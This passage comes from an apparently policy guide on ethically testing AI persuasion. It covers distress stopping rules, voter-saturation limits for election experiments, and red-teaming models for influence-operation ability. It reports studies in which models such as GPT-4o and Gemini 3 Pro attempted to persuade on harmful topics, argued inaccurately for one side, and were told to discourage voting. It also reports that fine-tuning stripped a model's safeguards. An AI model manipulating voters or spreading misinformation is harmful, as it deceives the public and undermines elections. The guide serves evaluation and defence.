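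*Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the trial plan for a vein-widening procedure in multiple sclerosis, includes a method for calculating this. The method starts with every possible rate equally likely and updates those probabilities as results arrive. With six events among 200 people, the probability that the true rate exceeds 2% is 89%, just short of the threshold. With seven it is 95%, so the study stops at the seventh event, before the other 1,800 people talk to the chatbot.

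| Tolerated rate | Events among the first 200 that halt the study | Chance of halting if the true rate equals the tolerated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 14% |
| 2% | 7 | 11% |
| 4% | 12 | 11% |

The angioplasty plan used the 4% rate. That rate seems too high for a study that offers its participants no medical benefit, because it would allow 80 out of 2,000 people to be badly upset.

The ministry also needs to know how often the rule would miss a real problem. If the true rate were 5%, the check at 200 people would halt the study about 88% of the time and miss the problem about 12% of the time. *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials* recommends choosing both an acceptable and an unacceptable rate, then using simulations to adjust the threshold, usually to between 80% and 95%. The simulations should include every planned check, because each one adds another chance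 of a false alarm.

If online recruitment fills all 2,000 places in an afternoon, the study will be over before anyone answers the next-day question. The ministry should open 200 places first and wait for the answers before admitting more people. It should also follow up with participants who don't reply, because they may be the most upset.

After a halt, an independent group compares the events with those among the first 200 people in the placebo group. If that group also had six or seven, the questionnaire may have caused them. Some medical trials require a much clearer difference before stopping. *Statistical analysis plan for the stepped wedge clinical trial Healing Right Way* describes a trial of rehabilitation after brain injury in which the safety committee could recommend stopping if serious events exceeded those in the control condition by three standard errors. Seven events against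 none would not meet that threshold, because the difference is about 2.7 standard errors. A high threshold makes sense when stopping could deprive patients of a useful treatment, but participants don't need a speed-limit chatbot.

Some events should stop the study the first time they happen. For example, if the chatbot encourages someone to harm themselves, the person on call should stop the study that day.

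### Harm that appears later

Some effects outlast the study and may include changes in attitudes it never set out to influence. After four weeks, people who had used the warmer chatbots in the study by Kirk and colleagues were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship than those who had used the colder ones, and 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. The researchers found neither effect a month after a single session. In the final week, participants became sadder about the conversations ending, so taking the chatbot away can itself cause distress. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a detailed explanation and resources on relationships with AI at the end of the study. A public body running a long study could also make the sessions less frequent towards the end.

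Follow-up surveys should measure distress and unintended beliefs as well as the target opinion, and should include the placebo group. If a change in opinion lasts, there may be nothing to treat, but the ministry can still tell people that the effect persisted.

Loss of trust is harder to detect. The ministry can ask participants before and after the study whether they believe its road-safety advice, but a study of 2,000 people is too small to rule out a fall of 0.05 standard deviations, which would matter if it spread to millions. People who read about the experiment in the news may lose trust too, so the ministry would also have to survey the wider public. If it works with an online community, it should ask the moderators months later whether members have become more suspicious of one another.

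The staff who read the flagged conversations also need protection, because they will repeatedly see abuse and threats of suicide. The ministry can limit their hours on this work, rotate the work among staff and provide counselling. Sen and colleagues warn that hostile groups may target researchers who study subjects such as hate speech. The ministry should publicly name the official responsible for the study, but it doesn't need to name the junior staff who read transcripts.

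## Keeping an experiment from changing an election

An experiment that sways an election can harm people who never took part in it. If the transport ministry's chatbot changed the outcome of a mayoral race, the whole town would live with the result for years, and debriefing the participants could not undo it. Ethics committees focus on risks to participants and seldom count this harm, and researchers seldom discuss it. In the supplement to *Making a Difference*, Slough (2023) examined 129 preregistered experiments on real elections. About 55% of the registrations reported ethics approval, but only two discussed the possibility of changing the election's outcome.

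### The principle on political impact

Under the tenth of APSA's 2020 principles, researchers generally should not "compromise the integrity of political processes for research purposes" unless the people they directly engage have consented. APSA allows exceptions when a study poses minimal risk to individuals and political outcomes, examines powerful people or institutions, or has some other justification for deception.

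APSA's example of minimal risk is a study in which researchers show people copies of real campaign advertisements on Facebook without asking for their consent. The risk to individuals is minimal if the advertisements resemble what they usually see. The risk to society is minimal if the advertisements contain nothing false or misleading and the study's scale isn't "liable to alter electoral outcomes".

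The principle doesn't usually apply when academics study something a third party is doing anyway, such as a party's canvassing, although researchers can't create and fund an organisation just to qualify for this exception. It also doesn't cover laboratory experiments in which informed volunteers change their minds and later vote differently. The ministry's open survey on speed limits would probably fall outside the principle for that reason, but a covert chatbot in a messaging app before a referendum would be covered. APSA gives no figure for how large a study must be before it is likely to alter an outcome.

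### The Montana mailers

In October 2014, researchers from Stanford University and Dartmouth College mailed 102,780 flyers about two state supreme court elections to voters in Montana. The elections were officially nonpartisan, but the flyers placed the candidates on an ideological scale alongside Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. They also carried the state seal and the words "Take this to the polls!" The researchers wanted to know whether the ideological information would make people less likely to leave the judicial contests blank, as about a quarter of voters had done in the June primary.

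*Protecting the Community* (Johnson, 2018) gives the most detailed account. Johnson, a political scientist in Montana, received one of the flyers and later assessed the study's ethics for the state's campaign regulator. The researchers sent 64,265 flyers to moderate and liberal-leaning voters in Democratic precincts and 38,515 to moderate and conservative-leaning voters in Republican ones. Complaints began as soon as the flyers arrived. The presidents of both universities sent an apology to every household that had received a flyer and asked voters to ignore it, at a cost of $50,000.

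In May 2015 the regulator found that the flyers were express advocacy, a legal category for campaign material about particular candidates, and that they broke Montana's campaign law. The universities paid $13,599.58 to settle the case in 2017 but still denied breaking the law.

No ethics committee reviewed the Montana study, which the researchers never submitted to either university. Dartmouth's committee had exempted a related study in New Hampshire, under a category meant for existing records. Johnson thinks a committee could well have approved the Montana study unchanged, because committees look for harm to individuals and a flyer doesn't harm the people who receive it. The researchers also took no legal advice, although the consultant who arranged the mailing had asked them about the required disclaimers.

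The researchers had considered the risk of changing the outcome, and chose these races partly because both incumbents had won easily in June. But outside conservative groups then spent $1.36 million supporting one of the challengers, so the June result was no longer a good forecast. The regulator also called the researchers "naïve" for expecting the study to be acceptable as long as it didn't change the result.

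Some universities give more specific advice. UC Riverside's *Guideline for Field Experiments and Elections* (2016) advises researchers to have a strong rationale when a study might affect a vote, keep messages factual, check election law, and calculate the smallest sample that would answer the question. But in a close race, even that sample may be large enough to change the result.

### How many voters are too many

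Slough (2024), in *Making a Difference*, proposes a limit that researchers can calculate before a study begins. The calculation starts with the saturation, S, the share of a district's registered voters whose exposure the experiment changes. If researchers get 5,000 of 500,000 registered voters to talk to a chatbot they wouldn't otherwise have used, S is 1%.

Let a be the share of those 5,000 people who would vote for the expected winner if nobody intervened. At worst, the experiment could cost that candidate all of their votes, or S × a of the electorate. At best, it could win over everyone else, adding S × (1 − a). Slough doesn't assume that a message works in the intended direction, so the largest possible change in the candidate's vote is the larger of the two:

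S × max(a, 1 − a)

A voter who switches from the leading candidate to the runner-up reduces the lead by two votes, because the leader loses one and the runner-up gains one. An experiment therefore can't change the winner if the lead is more than twice the number of voters whose votes it could change.

Nobody knows the lead in advance, so Slough uses a forecast to find a cautious margin, m, which the election has a 95% chance of exceeding. Researchers should go ahead only if

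2 × S × max(a, 1 − a) < m

Suppose the forecast for the district is a lead of 8% of registered voters, with a standard deviation of 3.65 points. The cautious margin is 8 − 1.645 × 3.65, or about 2%, which is 10,000 votes. If half the electorate votes, that is a lead of 4 points among the votes cast. In the worst case, everyone in the treatment group would have voted for the favourite (a = 1). Then 5,000 of them switching sides would produce a tie, so the researchers must treat fewer than 5,000 people. In the best case, the group is evenly split (a = 0.5), so only half of its members can switch away from the favourite, and the limit rises to just under 10,000.

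If the forecast is less certain, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the calculation gives 8 − 8.2, which is below zero, so no experiment is acceptable under Slough's rule, however small. When Slough applied the rule to Colorado's 2018 elections, no experiment was acceptable in 33 of the 65 state house districts and two of the seven US House districts.

The size of the electorate matters as much as the size of the study. The transport ministry's 500 speed-limit conversations could change the lead by at most 0.005% of the electorate in a national referendum with 20 million registered voters, but by up to 5% in a town with 20,000.

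One study can also affect several contests on the same ballot. In 1998, researchers used mail, phone calls and visits to encourage 18,580 people in New Haven, Connecticut, to vote. According to Slough's supplement, they made up about 1% of the state's registered voters but 35% of the city's. Yet the winner of the statewide attorney general's race led by only 2,684 votes. Slough thinks it highly unlikely that the experiment changed that result but can't rule it out.

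The Montana study looks far riskier by this measure. Its treatment group of 102,780 people would be nearer 15% of the state's registered voters than 15% of its population, the figure Johnson gives, since Montana has about a million residents. At that saturation, each favourite would have needed a lead of more than 15% of registered voters to be safe in the best case, and more than 30% in the worst. If half of registered voters voted, those would be leads of 30 and 60 points.

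### Interventions that would have happened anyway

Because S counts only people whose exposure the experiment changes, it can be much smaller than the number who see a message. In a 2010 experiment, about 60 million American Facebook users saw a banner with an "I voted" button. One of the researchers told Slough that, without the experiment, Facebook would have shown the banner to everyone in the study. The experiment therefore changed exposure only for the roughly 1.2 million people who got a plainer message or none, equal to about 0.9% of the country's registered voters.

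A government could abuse this reasoning by claiming that it had always intended to release its chatbot. The transport ministry should use this argument only if it published the decision to release the chatbot before anyone proposed the experiment. The ministry should also count the people from whom it withholds the chatbot, since going without useful voting information can change a vote too.

### Why public threads break the limit

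The basic calculation assumes that only people in the treatment group can respond. That is fairly plausible for a private chat, although participants may repeat the arguments at home. It isn't plausible for AI-written comments on a public forum.

In the district with 500,000 voters, replying to 1,000 local people would be well within the worst-case limit of 5,000. But if ten other local voters read each exchange, the comments could influence 11,000 people, and the study would fail even in the best case.

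If the researchers can't put an upper limit on the number of readers, they must assume the comments could influence every voter, so S is 1. The most the comments could change is then at least a, which is now the favourite's share of all registered voters. The favourite's lead is a minus the runner-up's share, so it can't be larger than a. Twice the possible change is at least 2a, which is more than the lead, so no contested election passes, even a landslide.

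Researchers who want to study AI-written posts near an election would do better to use a browser extension that shows the posts only to volunteers. A public comment is very unlikely to reach everyone, so researchers could try to justify a lower ceiling, perhaps with a platform's count of local readers. But that count could miss readers, because people share screenshots and a comment that attracts attention may spread far beyond its original thread.

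### Chatbots that argued for real candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion during real campaigns. In the United States, 2,306 people rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100. They named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them, then had a three-round conversation with an AI randomly assigned to argue for one of the candidates.

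The researchers ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 national elections. Science in Poland reports that the Canadian study took place in the week before the vote and the Polish one in the two weeks before. Another 501 people took part in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

According to Polskie Radio, the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. Science in Poland describes the effects in Canada and Poland as about three times as large. In Canada, the effect fell by more than half when the researchers barred the AI from using facts.

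An experiment can assign equal numbers of people to an AI arguing for each candidate and still give one group more false information. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts. The published peer reviews and replies for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) add that when the researchers compared opening replies from 12 models, the case for Trump was consistently less accurate than the case for Harris.

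Slough's method gives the largest change that each experiment could have made to the lead, if every participant who heard a persuasive AI had switched sides:

| Vote | People who heard a persuasive AI | Largest possible change in the lead (votes) |
|---|---|---|
| US presidency | 2,306 | 4,612 |
| Massachusetts ballot measure | 350 | 700 |
| Canadian federal election | 1,530 | 3,060 |
| Polish presidency | 2,118 | 4,236 |

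The national totals are tiny, but the United States chooses its president largely state by state. If participants came from each state in proportion to its population, a state with 3% of the country's voters would have supplied about 70 participants, who could have changed its lead by at most 140 votes. Several decisive states were too close to forecast in 2024, so Slough's rule would have excluded their residents while allowing the study in safe states.

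Canada elects its parliament in 343 districts, and the experiment had an average of four or five participants in each. Together, they could have changed a district's lead by about nine votes. A change that small would almost never affect who wins, but some races are that close. Slough examined a Brazilian experiment that gave voters information about local government in 46 municipalities, and five votes decided one of the mayoral races.

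### Safeguards in the election study

Lin and colleagues debriefed participants before the election to avoid affecting their votes. They explained that the AI had been instructed to persuade, that its messages were not impartial advice, and that official election websites and independent fact-checkers offered better information. The drawback is that the researchers measured only what people said they would do. Their description also doesn't mention correcting the specific false claims each person had heard, and general warnings do little to correct false beliefs.

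Sources disagree about what participants knew beforehand. Nature Asia reports that they knew the AI would try to persuade them. The researchers' supplement says American participants were told that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and that the study was about how humans and AI interact. The supplement is the better evidence because it describes the procedure in detail. If it is right, APSA's exclusion for informed volunteers fits this experiment poorly.

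In the American experiment, the researchers told the AI to discourage people from voting if they supported the other candidate, as Nai and Vargiu, two political scientists who reviewed the study, noticed. A public body shouldn't copy this either. One published reply discusses why a participant's vote might not make much difference. The researchers found no significant fall in opponents' stated likelihood of voting, but they couldn't have known that in advance. In Canada and Poland, they told the AI only to avoid encouraging opponents to vote.

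### Is the limit too strict?

The American results show that any likely effect is far smaller than the one Slough's limit allows for. The pro-Harris AI raised the share of people intending to vote for Harris by 2.1 points among 1,174 participants, or about 25 people. The pro-Trump AI raised Trump's share by 1.4 points among 1,132, or about 16 people. These would be the expected gains nationwide if participants voted as they said and the debriefing had no effect. Field experiments generally find small effects too, as Velez and colleagues did with their covert chatbot. Critics can reasonably ask why researchers should plan for every participant switching sides.

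Slough replies that an average from earlier studies can hide large effects in particular cases, and that the ethical question is about one actual election. Earlier studies also often measured support for a party or an incumbent, who may not be the likely winner.

When estimating how many votes an experiment could change, differences between elections matter more than differences between people. If a ministry exposes 5,000 voters to a chatbot's argument and the average effect on them is 2 percentage points, the experiment changes about 100 votes, however unevenly the effect is spread. But an average taken from quiet elections may be too low for an election in which a fresh scandal makes the argument unusually powerful.

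A public body with good evidence from a very similar treatment and setting could use a less extreme assumption. If it assumed that at most a quarter of treated voters would switch, the limit in the earlier example would rise from 5,000 to 20,000. It should publish the assumption and let an outside reviewer reject it. For a new or covert method, it should keep Slough's original limit.

Other critics argue that some experiments improve elections, for example by reducing fraud. But changing a result benefits some people and harms others, and researchers can rarely tell whether the benefits outweigh the harms. These critics also argue that many other things influence results, including the economy and even sports matches. Slough replies that researchers are responsible for the effects of their research in a way that nobody is for the effects of a sports match.

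Randomisation also makes little sense for someone who is sure that one result would be better. Such a person should target swing voters, not withhold the treatment from a random group of them. Slough would consider an outcome-changing experiment only if all of these conditions held:

- Researchers know beforehand that a particular outcome would improve people's welfare.
- They know that the intervention makes this outcome more likely.
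- They can't provide the intervention to everyone relevant.
- They don't know enough to target it better than chance would.

A government could hardly claim to meet the first condition in an election that decides whether it stays in power.

Experiments can stay within this limit and still be large enough to be useful. Detecting an effect as weak as that of eight weeks of covert persuasion takes about 13,600 people per group, far too many for one district like the one in the example. But researchers could treat 1,360 people in each of ten such districts, which could change the lead in each by at most 0.54% of registered voters. This works for separate local contests, but in a single national election all 13,600 people would count towards the same limit.

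### Lowering the risk

Moving a study to safer districts may produce results that don't apply to close races, where persuasion matters most. People in a landslide district know that their votes are unlikely to decide the outcome, so they may give up a position more easily or pay less attention than people in a close race.

Fictional candidates remove nearly all the risk, provided they don't resemble real ones. But participants have no existing loyalty to an invented politician and haven't already heard the arguments against them. Lin and colleagues suggest that the effects they measured were smaller in the United States because people already knew so much about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. By that reasoning, an experiment with invented candidates would probably overstate how much a chatbot can sway real voters. It would be more useful for comparing two models or prompts, and would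 be the right place to test messages that discourage voting.

Issues that are settled, or that nobody will vote on soon, have a similar weakness. One reviewer of the study by Lin and colleagues put the effects on the psychedelics measure at roughly 10 to 23 points, depending on the group, compared with about 3 points in the presidential race. If the transport ministry tested arguments about a speed limit that parliament had already fixed for ten years, it would avoid influencing a vote but might find people unusually willing to change their minds.

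Arguing both sides sacrifices little realism and should reduce the net effect on the result, but researchers need a larger sample to get a precise estimate for each side. The two sides can also receive unequal treatment. In the Massachusetts experiment, people with strong views either heard the opposing case or had a neutral chat, so 205 participants heard arguments against the measure and 145 heard arguments for it. The Montana researchers sent nearly 26,000 more flyers to the Democratic side because they expected fewer Democrats to vote. They meant this as balance, but many Democratic-leaning voters suspected a campaign trick because the flyers placed one incumbent close to an unpopular president. Slough's limit is the same for balanced experiments, because the two sides' effects may not cancel out.

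Researchers can also wait until after the vote. That protects the election just held, but participants then know who won, and their answers can no longer affect the result. Some of the effect may last until the next election. Slough notes that the same limit applies to that vote if the district boundaries and the assumptions about spillover still hold, but it may be a much closer vote than the first.

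If a study has to take place during a campaign, researchers should debrief participants immediately after the conversation. Many people vote early, by post or in person, so a participant could talk to the chatbot in the morning and vote that afternoon. A debriefing sent the day before the election would reach that participant too late.

Researchers can also measure a political action other than voting. Hackenburg and colleagues used petitions and donations, which let them study real behaviour without trying to change votes. APSA regards inviting people to sign a petition as low-risk in a democracy with secure political rights but potentially dangerous under an authoritarian government that might punish signatories. The scientific drawback is that nobody knows how well signing a petition predicts voting.

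### When the government is on the ballot

Slough's rule concerns only who wins, and she doesn't claim that meeting it makes a study ethical. A government also owes voters neutrality, because it uses public money and official authority while its own leaders compete for those voters' support. It could breach that duty even in a district where the experiment couldn't change who wins.

Many residents objected to the researchers' use of the state seal on the Montana flyers. The seal made a university project look like government advice. A ministry could legitimately use its own seal, and voters might trust its chatbot more because of it. If that chatbot argued for the governing party, even as one half of a balanced experiment, the state would be paying for its own ministers' campaign messages. If the model were also less accurate when arguing for one party than for the other, the state would be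 spreading misinformation unevenly, about its opponents or itself.

Several countries restrict what officials may do before a vote. Under British election guidance, departments should postpone or abandon one-off research that could be controversial or relates to an election issue. In the last 28 days before a referendum held under the Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000, ministers and most publicly funded bodies may not publish material that argues for either side. In the United States, the Hatch Act forbids federal employees to use their official authority to affect an election result.

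Legislators didn't write these laws with chatbot experiments in mind, and it is debatable whether a private conversation with a research participant counts as publishing. Four weeks is also too short, because part of a chatbot's effect can last for months. A public body should therefore stop persuasive conversations about contested issues several months before a scheduled vote. If an election is called unexpectedly, the body should immediately pause recruitment and debrief all participants.

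Permission from an election authority helps but isn't enough. APSA warns that a corrupt authority might approve only the interventions that support those in power. If an experiment involves real parties or candidates, the government should let an independent body choose the topic and timing and decide whether to stop it. Opposition parties should be able to see its plan beforehand.

The same body should fix the publication date before anyone sees the results. Otherwise ministers could release a finding that embarrasses their opponents a week before the vote, or delay one that embarrasses the government until after it.

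## Testing influence-operation abilities without producing usable propaganda

An influence operation is a coordinated campaign to shift opinion, usually while hiding who is behind it. A government may want to know whether a new AI model could run one. Testing the model on real voters would subject them to covert propaganda and leave the government with a finished campaign that someone could leak or reuse. Researchers instead use red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system do something harmful to find its weaknesses. They do this in a setting where the results can't reach the public.

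Suppose an election agency wants to know whether a model could convince voters that postal ballots routinely go missing. The model would have to comply with the request, write convincing material, run a network of accounts for weeks, and change readers' minds. The agency can test each of these separately.

| Part of the operation | What the agency measures | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness | How often the model tries to do what it is told | None |
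| Content | How its articles and posts compare with those of real campaigns | A few expert raters |
| Planning and coordination | How much of a campaign it completes without human help | None, if the network is simulated |
| Effect | How far its material changes readers' opinions | Consenting volunteers, who can read harmless material |

Separate results for each ability are more useful than a single overall result because the people running an operation can supply whatever the model lacks. A model that writes well but can't manage accounts would still help someone who already has the accounts. But separate tests can miss what a model can do by combining abilities, such as noticing that readers ignored a message and rewriting it.

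### Scoring attempts instead of success

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures only models' willingness to persuade. In its Attempt to Persuade Eval, developed at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, one AI model is told to argue for a statement. A second model plays a person who rates their belief in that statement at 20 or less out of 100. After each of the persuader's messages, an evaluator model decides whether it attempted to persuade, and another model identifies refusals. The conversation lasts three rounds, and the whole test takes 10 to 30 minutes.

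The test covers 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories and clearly harmful acts such as mass murder. Every model tried to persuade on all the harmless topics. On the clearly harmful ones, GPT-4o tried in 59 of 100 cases. It refused all 100 requests for direct help with the same acts, so a safety test that used only such requests would have missed the problem.

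Counting a model's attempts to persuade doesn't require knowing whether the simulated listener reacts as a person would. The results still depend somewhat on which models act as the listener and the evaluator. When Kowal and colleagues varied these, GPT-4o's attempt rate on clearly harmful topics ranged from 56% to 74%.

Three researchers also labelled a sample of messages by hand. The evaluator agreed with their majority verdict 84% of the time overall and 77% of the time on clearly harmful topics. Its accuracy in ordinary use is probably higher, because the researchers oversampled hard cases and left out obvious refusals.

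Errors like these matter most when attempts are rare. Suppose the election agency's evaluator catches 90% of real attempts but also flags 5% of harmless replies. If it reports attempts in 10% of conversations, the true rate is

(0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.06

So about 6% of conversations contain a real attempt, and nearly half of the reported attempts are false alarms. The agency should have people label a few hundred messages from its own test so it can make this correction.

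The evaluator can't tell a strong attempt from a weak one. When GPT-4o was asked to persuade at one of 100 levels of intensity, the evaluator identified the level correctly only about 2% of the time. The score therefore records only whether a model tried to persuade. The test also lasts only three rounds. Over ten rounds, models drifted off the subject and made fewer attempts, so three rounds reveal little about a campaign that lasts for weeks.

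*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results for newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade on fewer than 10% of the clearly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro tried on almost all of them, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing two sentences from the instructions reduced Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 75%, and a setting that made it reason for longer reduced the rate from about 90% to 25%. An agency that tests only one setting could therefore badly misjudge a model, so it should test every setting the public can use, with several versions of the instructions.

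### Using harmless material

To test the quality of a model's writing, the agency has to let it write something. It could give the model a briefing on an invented country, with its parties, newspapers and voting rules, and ask for a campaign against postal voting there. This makes the output harder to use in a real country, but a general story about missing ballots might need only a change of names. The scenario should therefore depend on invented details, such as a ferry that carries all the ballots from one island.

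An invented country makes the test less realistic. The model can't draw on what it knows about real grievances, so its material may be weaker than a real campaign's. The model may also be more willing to help because there are no real voters to deceive. The agency should therefore use real countries to test willingness, since it can record whether the model tried to help and then discard the text. It should use the invented country only to judge quality.

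Tests that use harmless topics have a similar limit. Researchers can compare two models' writing by asking each to argue that cake is better than pie, but the results can't show whether either model would refuse to incite violence. In the 2025 test, models that almost always refused clearly harmful topics argued about harmless ones as readily as models that complied with nearly everything.

The agency could also have the model argue for something true, such as the safety of postal voting, and use the effect on volunteers to estimate how well it could argue the opposite. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, this estimate would have been about right for standard GPT-4o, but it would have overstated Gemini 3 Pro's ability to mislead by more than half and understated Claude Opus 4.6's by about a quarter.

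Average effects also conceal differences in how people respond. In the first of those experiments, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues also had participants write mock social media posts. Hearing the case against a theory made the posts much more accurate, while hearing the case for it had little effect on them. A test based on true arguments could therefore exaggerate how readily people would pass on false ones.

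Researchers can also compare AI-written material with propaganda that is already public. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein et al., 2024) compared articles from covert campaigns linked to Russia or Iran with versions written by GPT-3. About 24% of Americans who had not read an article agreed with its main claim, compared with 47% of those who read the original and 44% of those who read the GPT-3 version. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the comparison is still useful because it measures AI against material that propagandists published. Reusing the originals adds little new danger, but the AI versions are new propaganda and need careful handling. A current model may also have seen the originals in training, in which case it could score well by imitating them.

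### Simulated people and closed networks

Simulated readers would let the agency test a harmful message without showing it to anyone. Researchers dispute how closely simulated readers resemble people. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects but tended to be too large.

Simulated effects can correlate highly with real ones and still be the wrong size. If three messages move simulated readers by 4, 8 and 12 points and real readers by 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect, but the simulation exaggerates every effect fourfold. The simulation may also rank messages less reliably when the agency compares ten versions of one message, because their real effects will differ much less than the effects of 70 unrelated experiments.

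Simulated people can also change how the model under test behaves, as they did in Google DeepMind's manipulation study. The agency could check its simulation by showing a dozen harmless messages to both real volunteers and simulated readers, and publishing how their responses differ. That check would be weaker evidence of the simulation's accuracy for harmful messages, which people may resist more strongly than the simulation predicts.

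To test planning and coordination, the agency could build a copy of a social media site on computers with no internet connection. The model would control some accounts, and other AI systems would play the other users. Researchers could record whether the model keeps each persona consistent, times its posts sensibly and recovers when a moderator removes an account.

A closed network without realistic moderation would make an operation look too easy, because real platforms hide suspicious accounts, as Reddit did in the Zurich experiment. The agency could ask a platform to run its detection tools on the simulated accounts. The platform would need only the accounts' posting patterns, which reveal less than the posts themselves.

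### What developers have tested

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports tests of single requests, longer conversations and whole campaigns. The single-request test used 300 harmful requests, such as for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them. Including legitimate requests is good practice because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Even with no failures on 300 harmful requests, the true failure rate could be as high as 1%.

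Both models did worse in simulated conversations that followed the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. Even a small failure rate matters because an operator can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of succeeding, 20 attempts would give a 71% chance (1 − 0.94²⁰) of at least one success. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, and the developer may ban the account before an attempt succeeds. These figures also leave out the extra monitoring Anthropic uses once a model is public.

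For the campaign test, Anthropic asked models to plan and run an entire operation without human help. The latest models refused nearly every task when their safeguards were in place. Without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks. The company concluded that these models would still need substantial human direction.

*Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview results, describes a test with two scenarios, each scored on 70 criteria. Mythos Preview was more capable than earlier models but couldn't effectively manage personas and networks, coordinate the delivery of content, or deceive people at scale without human help. Independent evaluators reached the same conclusion. Those abilities are central to an influence operation, so meeting half the criteria doesn't mean a model could run half a campaign. A public body should publish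 the score for each ability as well as the average.

Testing the model with safeguards shows what an ordinary customer could get it to do, while testing it without them shows what could happen if someone stole the model or removed its safeguards. A public body usually needs the developer's help to test without safeguards, unless the developer has published the model for anyone to download.

Google's documentation for Gemini 3 Pro covers both the model's willingness to manipulate people and its success in changing their minds. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google found that the model attempted manipulation more often than earlier models but saw no evidence that it was more effective. The odds that a participant would change their mind had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5, but the margins of error were very wide. Kowal and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the newer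 model is more effective. That is a reasonable guess, but the results are also compatible with no increase. Google would need to test more participants to find out, and until it does, its lack of evidence for an increase shouldn't reassure anyone.

For harmful manipulation, the EU's code of practice covers models' abilities and tendencies as well as their effects, and it accepts many kinds of test, including red-teaming, simulations and studies with people. This flexibility suits a young field, but one company can report how often its model refuses requests while another reports how much its model changes people's beliefs, and regulators can't compare the two results. The EU's AI Office could reduce this problem by asking every developer to run a small common set of tests alongside the developer's own.

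### Learning from real misuse

Developers can also study attempted operations without creating any propaganda. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Influence operations are one of its seven categories, and the offenders across the report include state propaganda institutions. In its cyber cases, the company tries to estimate how much AI added to an operation's speed, scale and depth. An election agency could base its test scenarios on such cases, but they include only the most notable operations that Anthropic detected.

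Counts of misuse are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of conversations in a one-week sample of 250,000, or about five, broke the company's election rules. If five were the true weekly average, chance alone would usually produce between one and nine, so the company couldn't detect a modest rise from a sample of this size. The sample came from its consumer app, so it would miss a professional operation that connected its own software directly to the model. Even a few violations could matter, because one successful conversation could supply hundreds of posts.

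The timing of the sample matters too. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that more than 5% of American conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the share in the earlier sample. It also found that misuse remained rare, and that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures than in prominent contests. Tests of election safeguards should therefore include obscure races, where voters may have little other information.

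Some election safeguards don't directly address influence operations. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) describes a link to Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles official voting information. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announces a similar link for ChatGPT. These services may help people check false rumours about polling stations, but a public body still has to test whether the models would write such rumours.

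### Handling what the model produces

A study of phishing shows how researchers can test deceptive content without deploying it. Phishing emails trick people into opening harmful links or giving away information. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write personalised phishing emails for 180 American workers, who knew the emails were simulated. The emails stayed inside the survey and contained no working links. As the model received more information about a person's job and colleagues, the share of links the workers said they would open rose from 31.9% to 43.0%.

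Those figures can't predict how many people would click in a real inbox, because participants were expecting phishing and saw no genuine emails. Francia and colleagues cite another team that sent AI-written phishing emails to about 7,700 people and measured their clicks. That gave more realistic results, but the team had to deceive people at work. Francia and colleagues thought naming real coworkers and projects in such emails would put participants and their employers at risk.

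The election agency has more dangerous material to protect, so it should cut every connection to live accounts. The model's "post" button should only write to a log, and the agency should check this with a harmless message before the test begins. If the test requires web search, the model can search a stored copy.

An automatic evaluator should score the outputs first and save only the scores the agency needs. Two named staff members can then check a random sample and any low-confidence cases. This limits how many people see the propaganda while still letting the agency find the evaluator's mistakes. An access log should record everyone who opens an output.

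The agency should delete the remaining text by a fixed date. Francia and colleagues plan to delete their restricted records by 31 May 2028, three years after they finished collecting data. The agency should also make sure suppliers delete their copies. Participants' browsers sent their workplace details directly to OpenAI, which may keep such data for up to 30 days to monitor abuse. An agency that needs stricter control should negotiate immediate deletion or run a model on its own computers.

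Deleting everything would prevent outsiders from checking a disputed result. An independent auditor could keep a small encrypted sample until the period for challenges ends.

A model without safeguards may be more dangerous than anything it writes during the test. After Kowal and colleagues removed GPT-4o's safeguards through extra training, its refusal rates on five kinds of clearly harmful topic fell from 9–39% to 0–2%. The agency should store such a model as securely as it would a list of participants' names, and delete it after the test.

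### What to publish

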